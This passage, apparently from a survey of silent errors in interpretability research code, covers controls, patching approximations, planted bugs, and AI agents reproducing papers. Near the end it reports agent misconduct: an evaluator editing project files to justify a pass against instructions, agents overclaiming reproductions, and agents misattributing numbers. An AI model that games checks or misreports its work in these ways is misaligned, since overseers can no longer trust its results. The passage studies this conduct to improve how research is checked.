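The opposite test is to shuffle the labels, which should bring the score down to 50%. A probe with 768 weights can memorize almost any labelling of 800 reviews, so if the script tests on its training reviews by mistake, the shuffled score will be far above 50%. With 200 test reviews, chance alone moves the score by about 3.5 points, which is why *Human Interventions as Labels* averages five shuffles. The test can miss duplicates that appear in both the training and test data. If the script shuffles row by row, the copies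 get unrelated labels and the shuffled score stays near 50%.

A probe can pass both tests and still reveal little about the model. The same study trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would ask an unnecessary question, and their AUROC was close to 1. But a baseline using only the prompt's words and layout scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on Qwen.

Positive controls can also show that a method doesn't work at a particular token. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lies within the span of three moral directions in OLMo-3, at the token just before the model's reply. Directions for moral content should have scored high, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557, so a low score for refusal at this token would have been uninformative.

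This happened because activations there vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions. A random direction in that many dimensions typically has $\sqrt{3/14.7}$, or 0.45, of its length within any three of them.

A second outcome can serve as a positive control for patching. When Reblitz-Richardson patched moral content into Llama's activations, the model's moral judgements changed consistently, which showed that the patch worked. Its refusals changed erratically, which on its own would have suggested a broken patch. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the requests, so refusals had little room to increase.

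Patching also needs negative controls that change the activations by about as much as the real patch does. *Human Interventions as Labels* moved activations along random directions, which reversed at most 1 of 74 decisions. But each patch moved an activation to the other group's average, and the two groups have almost the same average along a random direction, so the random patches were small. The paper acknowledges that they test the patching code rather than the effect of an equally large push. *RouteVerify* avoids this by giving its random changes the same length as the real ones. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two other controls. One patches the same attention heads from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other patches randomly chosen heads.

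### Shortcuts need exact measurements

Code can pass all these tests and still rank components wrongly if the method is an approximation. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one gradient. If $M$ is the score, $a$ the original activation and $\delta$ the change, the two methods compute

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) \quad \text{(exact)}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta \quad \text{(estimate)}$$

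Attribution patching estimates the result of exact patching by assuming that the score changes linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested it on a task where GPT-2 must work out which of two people receives an object. One attention head in layer 4 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

They propose to flag unreliable estimates with the ratio

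$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{T} H \delta|}{2|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

where $H$ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. The misjudged head had a ratio of 1.32, well above their cut-off of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the cut-off flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a researcher can patch them all. On a larger model, the researcher needs to run exact patching on the top-ranked heads and a random sample of the others, because a shortlist of 20 would have excluded the head ranked 27th.

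### A second implementation

Another person can reimplement the analysis from its description and compare the numbers, which is how the vision-language team found its misaligned assignments. This works best when the two versions share as little as possible. Two scripts that both loaded Gemma 2 9B with the wrong attention scalar would have produced matching results, and a second version that reused ROME's code would have had the same bug.

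The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* shows that a careful reimplementation can still leave many questions unanswered. J-Lens, a 2026 method from Anthropic, multiplies an activation by a fitted matrix $J$ before applying the logit lens. The post's author, a self-described beginner, rewrote the method to run on an old Mac and tested the code in two ways. With $J$ set to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the results matched the logit lens exactly. The gradients matched the measured effects of small changes to within about one part in a million.

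J-Lens then did worse than the ordinary logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. But neither test had checked how the code fits $J$ to text. Raising one fitting parameter from 0 to 32 improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Running the new code on a model for which Anthropic reported good results would have been a useful positive control. Without it, readers can't tell whether the method fails on GPT-2 or the fitting went wrong.

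The author also caught a false success by reading the predictions. When the code kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$, J-Lens appeared to win at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top predictions, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

Two programs in the same project can also check each other. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, the evaluation program had to reproduce the unedited model's earlier behaviour before anyone looked at the results for edited models. It didn't, because it failed to stop at the end of the model's turn and turned "ACTION: d1" into "ACTION: d1user". This error made the unedited model look worse than it was, so every edit looked better.

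Some errors pass every automatic check. The same project applied a Gemma Scope SAE to activations from a library that had altered the model's weights. The reconstruction error was 8.65, which looked alarming enough that somebody read the code and found the mismatch. After the fix, the error was still 8.58, because the metric divided by the variation between prompts and the paired prompts were nearly identical. The error would have been high with or without the mismatch, so the check could not detect it.

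In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026), the formula for one standard error was wrong in two successive versions. For a difference that combines four independent measurements, each with standard error $s$, the correct value is $\sqrt{4s^2} = 2s$. One version used the average, $s$, which produced a positive finding that the project withdrew the same day. Somebody found the error while deriving the formula again for a follow-up experiment. The project also reported a correlation with the arbitrary order in which a script listed the checkpoints. Its six automatic checks inspected the data and couldn't detect this problem.

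*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a length limit that cut off long replies, mostly in one arm of an experiment. The program recorded plausible rejections instead of errors. Only a final sceptical review of the finished analysis caught the problem, by examining why those particular rounds had failed.

### Planting a bug on purpose

Checks can have bugs too. In *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a study of hardware errors in matrix multiplication, the code counted an error as detected if a difference exceeded a threshold. Severe errors made some differences undefined, and comparing an undefined value with the threshold returned false, so the code recorded those errors as undetected. The project withdrew a finding caused by this bug. A parity test that stops the run if the difference is above 0.0001 has the same flaw. A test that continues only if the difference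 is below 0.0001 is safer, because an undefined difference then stops the run.

Researchers can find such flaws by planting a bug and seeing whether a check catches it, as the vision-language team did with its scrambled files. For the sentiment pipeline, they could drop one review's label, read the wrong token or hook the MLP.

The best catch rates come from other kinds of software. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in scientific code that AI agents had written, and its checks stopped 64. The last check was a language model that reviewed the code. Depending on the model, it caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. Most of its objections to those changes pointed to real weaknesses.

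Planted bugs are usually easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. Its fixed rules caught every planted error of the kinds they were written for, and its language-model checks caught 70% to 90%. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. People tend to write checks for the same errors they think to plant. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of cloud software, also warns that a planted bug can be useful for testing without resembling the faults that remain in real programs.

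A planted bug that no check catches may be harmless. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) therefore trains the clean and faulty versions of a model several times and keeps only faults that change performance significantly. In the sentiment study, an undetected bug that lowers the score from 88% to 79% exposes a gap in the checks, but one that lowers it only to 87.9% is probably not worth adding a test for.

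### Models with known circuits

The most demanding positive control is a network whose algorithm the researcher already knows. The tool Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, but most of their weights are zero, unlike a trained network's. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to have more realistic weights. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2.

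Training compares the network $N$ with the program $P$ while swapping internal values between two inputs, $b$ and $s$. It minimizes the sum of an ordinary loss on the task and two others:

$$\text{Loss}\big(P(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\; N(b;\, \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

$V$ is a variable in the program, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network assigned to it. The first loss trains the network so that swapping $\Pi(V)$ changes its output in the same way that swapping $V$ changes the program's output. In the second loss, $U$ is a part of the network with no assigned variable, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. This loss trains the network so that swaps outside the circuit don't change the output. An earlier training method lacked the second loss, and parts outside the intended circuit still affected its networks' outputs.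 Training for the 16 main models continued until both conditions held in every validation case, which usually took 1 to 8 hours on one GPU.

To test a pipeline, a researcher can download one of these models, search for its circuit and compare the result with the known answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried five search methods on the 16 main models. ACDC, which patches connections one by one, clearly beat a method called subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), although a comparison on circuits found by hand had shown little difference. A method based on simple gradients did poorly, perhaps partly because the benchmark's models have unusually small gradients, which may result from training them to perfection.

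The models are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Their creators consider them unsuitable for evaluating SAEs. When the team set activations to zero, some parts outside the circuits affected the output, so either the known circuits are partly wrong or zeroing is an unreliable test.

New models of this kind need checks of their own. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) made 30 more candidates, reloaded each from its saved weights and compared it with its program. Twenty-one failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 circuits. Researchers can use these to test explanations of what a component does, as well as claims about where it is.

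### Errors against checks

The table applies when the reference model is correct, the prompts are several tokens long and the batches contain several prompts. The positive control is the exclamation-mark probe. A tick means the check should catch the error, a tilde means it sometimes will, and a dash means it will miss the error.

| Error | Output parity | Self-patch | Whole-layer patch | Last-layer lens | Sum of parts | Token changes | Positive control | Shuffled labels | Second implementation |
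|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model loaded instead of base | ~ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ~ |
| Wrong attention scaling | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ~ |
| BOS token omitted | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ~ |
| Layer index off by one throughout | – | – | – | ~ | ~ | – | – | – | ~ |
| Vector saved at one layer, patched at the next | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| MLP output read as residual stream | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ |
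| Token position off by one | – | – | – | ~ | – | ✓ | ~ | – | ✓ |
| Last state normalized twice | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Patch reaches only the first prompt | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Saved vectors under the wrong samples | – | – | – | ~ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Predictions and labels in mismatched shapes | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Probe tested on its training data | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |

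Output parity can't detect a wrong layer index because the index doesn't affect the logits. The model runs all 12 blocks whether the script saves entry 8 or entry 9. Comparing every layer with Hugging Face also misses the error, because entry 9 matches the Hugging Face entry 9, but the researcher wanted entry 8. A whole-layer patch passes too, since copying the full residual stream at any depth reproduces the source run.

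Checking that the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's output logits will catch an off-by-one error that runs throughout the script, because the script will apply the lens to the output of block 10 instead of block 11 and the logits won't match. The check won't catch a single typo, such as a 9 instead of an 8.

Shuffling the labels fails to catch the error in array shapes for another reason. When half the labels are positive, that bug always gives 50% accuracy, which is what a researcher expects from shuffled labels, so the broken script passes. Any test whose expected result is no effect has this weakness, so a positive control needs to come first.

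The row for the BOS token is almost empty because most of these tests start from token IDs. *Human Interventions as Labels* requires the program that generates replies and the program that measures activations to produce the same tokens from the same prompt. This catches differences between the two programs but not mistakes they share. TransformerLens also checks the quality of generated text, and lists BOS, padding and chat templates among the usual causes of failure. Printing the decoded tokens of a few prompts is even easier.

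### What the checks cost

The seven tests run in minutes on GPT-2 small. Output parity needs a second implementation of the model, which Hugging Face provides for most open models. The positive control and the shuffled labels reuse saved activations, so they only require training a few more probes. Rewriting the whole analysis can take days, so it makes most sense for the result that a paper's conclusion depends on.

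A script that passes its tests on GPT-2 may still fail on Llama, which normalizes its last hidden state before returning it, or on OLMo-3, which normalizes each block's output. Researchers can repeat the tests on a tiny model with the new architecture and random weights, because the expected results don't depend on training. They then need one parity test on the full model to catch wrong settings or weights.

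The tiny model's normalization gains need random values too. A new Llama model starts with every gain equal to 1, and with equal gains a second normalization changes almost nothing, so the last-layer lens test would pass even if the code normalized twice.

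## Can AI agents find these errors by rerunning the research?

Rewriting another team's analysis can take a person days, so few people do it before citing a paper. AI agents could make it routine. An agent is a language model that can open files, write and run code, and choose its next step based on the output. The agents in *Ekka*, for example, tracked down faults in serving software.

A silent error rarely leaves a trace in a paper, because the paper describes the computation its authors meant to run. If the hook in the sentiment study copies the MLP's output by mistake, the authors will still write that a probe on the residual stream after layer 8 scored 79%, and no reviewer can tell from that sentence that anything is wrong. An agent that runs the code can find the error by comparing the hooked vector with the real residual stream. Running the script unchanged will return 79% again, so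 the agent has to test intermediate values or rewrite the step from the paper's description.

### Thirty interpretability projects

MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues introduced in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), judges interpretability research by running its code. The agents work through pass-or-fail checklists. Some items cover coherence, including whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusion. To check reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiment without seeing the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. Another tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

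The February 2026 evaluation covered 30 projects: ten replications by an AI agent, ten agent studies of open questions, and ten human-written repositories. One human expert judged each project with the same checklists. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 that they had missed. The experts spent 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent typically took under 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

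Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms. The experts rated the quality of the automated evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, but those experts were three of the paper's authors. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run reported one. Under that rule, a check that wrongly fails good work 5% of the time would wrongly fail it 14% of the time. Some disagreements were only about style, such as whether repeated blocks of code counted as redundant.

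The benefit of running the code is clearer. Bai and colleagues also tested one evaluator that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, slightly worse than a coin toss. Both tended to mark too many items as failed.

One of the agent replications studied how GPT-2 predicts acronyms. In its report, the circuit's score, a correlation between logits, was 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three runs. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention and the human expert didn't flag as a problem. MechEvalAgent followed the stated instructions and used the whole dataset. If it had reused the original code, it would have got 0.66 again. Using 20 examples was a choice rather than a bug, but it made the circuit look worse than it was.

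Another agent concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a third project, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The human experts found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, the report presented a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over several tasks, but it came from a translation task alone.

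The evaluator also needs monitoring. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

A larger audit suggests that agents can check code without raising many false alarms. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, examined 100 randomly chosen machine learning papers. Their agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code and wrote executable checks for about half of them. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. The audit doesn't show how many errors the agent missed.

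### One hundred conference papers

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one number to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget. A separate language model graded each run from its logs and outputs instead of the agent's report.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent overall, reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and weights. Its rate fell to 27% when it had to train the model itself and to 12% when there was no code. Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15% of the papers without code.

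Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so their results don't show the limits of what agents can do. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code fully reproduced every paper that used Python, 75% of those that used R and 71% of those that used Stata. OpenAI's Codex fully reproduced 25%, 42% and 29% of the same papers, respectively. These rates are only loosely comparable with RECLAIM's, because reproducing a statistical analysis is usually easier than training a neural network, but the gap between the two agents shows how much a reproduction rate depends on the agent.

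The RECLAIM agents also judged their own success badly. They claimed 128 reproductions in 400 attempts, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the grader confirmed.

Several of the agents' failures resemble the silent errors in earlier sections. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 18 of the 136 attempts where the authors had released everything, the agent measured the wrong released model or file. For seven papers, the settings in a model card or configuration file differed from those in the paper, so even a careful agent could have run the wrong experiment.

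RECLAIM's attempts cost an average of $12, partly because each targeted the cheapest experiment that supported the paper's main claim. Reproducing a whole paper can cost far more. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a project by SAI, which one of Bai's co-authors helped found, that tried to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at the ICML conference. The median cost was about $8,900. The project completed 105 reproductions, of which 34 confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims.

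### What a failed reproduction shows

In 76 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was a mistake by the agent, a different random seed, different hardware or an error in the paper, because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers.

A weak agent's failure to reproduce a result is little evidence that the result is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 published results are wrong, and an agent reproduces 41% of the correct results and none of the wrong ones. It will fail on all 50 wrong results and about 560 correct ones, so only 8% of its failures are on wrong results. If the agent could reproduce 95% of the correct results, that figure would be 51%.

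Different agents can also reach different answers about the same paper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers. Agents falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of the papers, but independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Reviewers later rejected some of the supposed falsifications and confirmed real errors, including padding tokens that distorted an evaluation and a loss function that differed between the paper and its code.

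A failure is more informative when the agent can locate its cause, as with the 20 examples in the acronym study. Anyone can check that line of code, even if the agent is generally unreliable.

A successful reproduction doesn't rule out a silent error either. In at least 58 of RECLAIM's 73 successes, the agent ran the authors' own main script. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) more directly tests the effect of having the original code by varying how much information two agents get when they try to reproduce a published social science analysis. With the code, both agents matched every published number exactly, and they would have done the same if an error in the code had made those numbers wrong.

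### Published circuits as an answer key

Researchers also test interpretability agents by asking them to rediscover published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 this way. The agent received the list of components in a known circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could run the logit lens, patch activations and look at attention patterns. Its explanations seemed competitive with human ones across six tasks, but so did those from a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

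Haklay and colleagues warn that the published answers can be wrong. An earlier paper had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. They checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks for an arguably better answer.

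Claude also already knew some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the components and functions of the circuit GPT-2 uses to work out which of two people receives an object. It never mentioned this knowledge during the analysis, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Bai and colleagues suspect that similar prior knowledge led to the "strongly supports" conclusion about the −4.2% circuit, which came from a replication of the same famous study.

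To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{scrambled result}$$

Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have picked out the real pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the test doesn't show which. An agent that can give the right explanation from partly scrambled results might also give it when a hook is faulty, in which case its correct answer would be poor evidence that the pipeline works.

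Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that decide where a head looks (KQ) and those that decide what it writes (OV) in separate runs, and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

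The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the predictions changed and is 0 if they didn't. A good explanation should group heads that are close together. On four of the five tasks with reported scores, groupings that scored better also tended to match the experts' groupings. However, the score doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads and wrongly describe them all as comma detectors without lowering its score.

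### Errors that agents add

Agents write research code as well as check it, and they produce results much faster than people can review them. The participants in Abid's account published 6,816 logbooks in 19 days. Bai's experts needed 2.2 hours per project, and at that rate reviewing all the logbooks would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

Many of the wrong numbers in agents' papers come from real experiments. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that nine agents had written on open problems in several sciences. They traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A plotting script that loads last week's results produces the same kind of error. A program that only checks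 whether a number appears in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

Their own program also checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right result. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, but most of the uncertified ones that the reviewers examined were also correct. Checks like this need saved output. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of the AI research systems it surveyed release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records.

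Two studies from the second half of 2026 measured how well agents do interpretability research. In *Mechanist* (2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues asked three systems to test the main claims of 16 interpretability papers without seeing the papers or their code. Three human experts scored each attempt. Mechanist, the team's own system, got 92.2% for carrying out the experiments, 87.2% for its use of data, 86.5% for analysing the results and 83.3% for experimental design. Claude Code scored roughly 9% to 13% lower. These are average marks on a checklist, not the share of conclusions that were correct. The gaps between systems were smaller when language models did the scoring, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the experts noticed subtler mistakes.

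*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the best SAE latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, among the 131,072 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary. The best agent scored 65.82 overall, compared with 85.56 for latents chosen by experts. It came close to the experts at finding latents that separate texts with the concept from other texts (92.91 against 98.92), but did much worse at finding latents that steer the model's output towards the concept (31.47 against 57.75).

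Some agents ran a suitable test and then misread the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a latent that responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a latent for clinical symptoms and chose one that scored 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, which it treated as negligible in its report. But Opus 5 rejected a promising latent for cats after testing it on "Copycat killer" and finding that it detected the letters "cat".

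Neither study reports how often silent errors occur in agents' own pipelines. Tan and colleagues supplied a working tool for reading the latents, so their agents could not hook the wrong layer. Wang and colleagues had agents write and run experiments, but reported broad scores rather than counts of bugs.

Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that an agent will fix it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help and sent their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. The reviews raised many of the problems that the original authors later gave as reasons for rejecting both of the agents' papers. The agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach.
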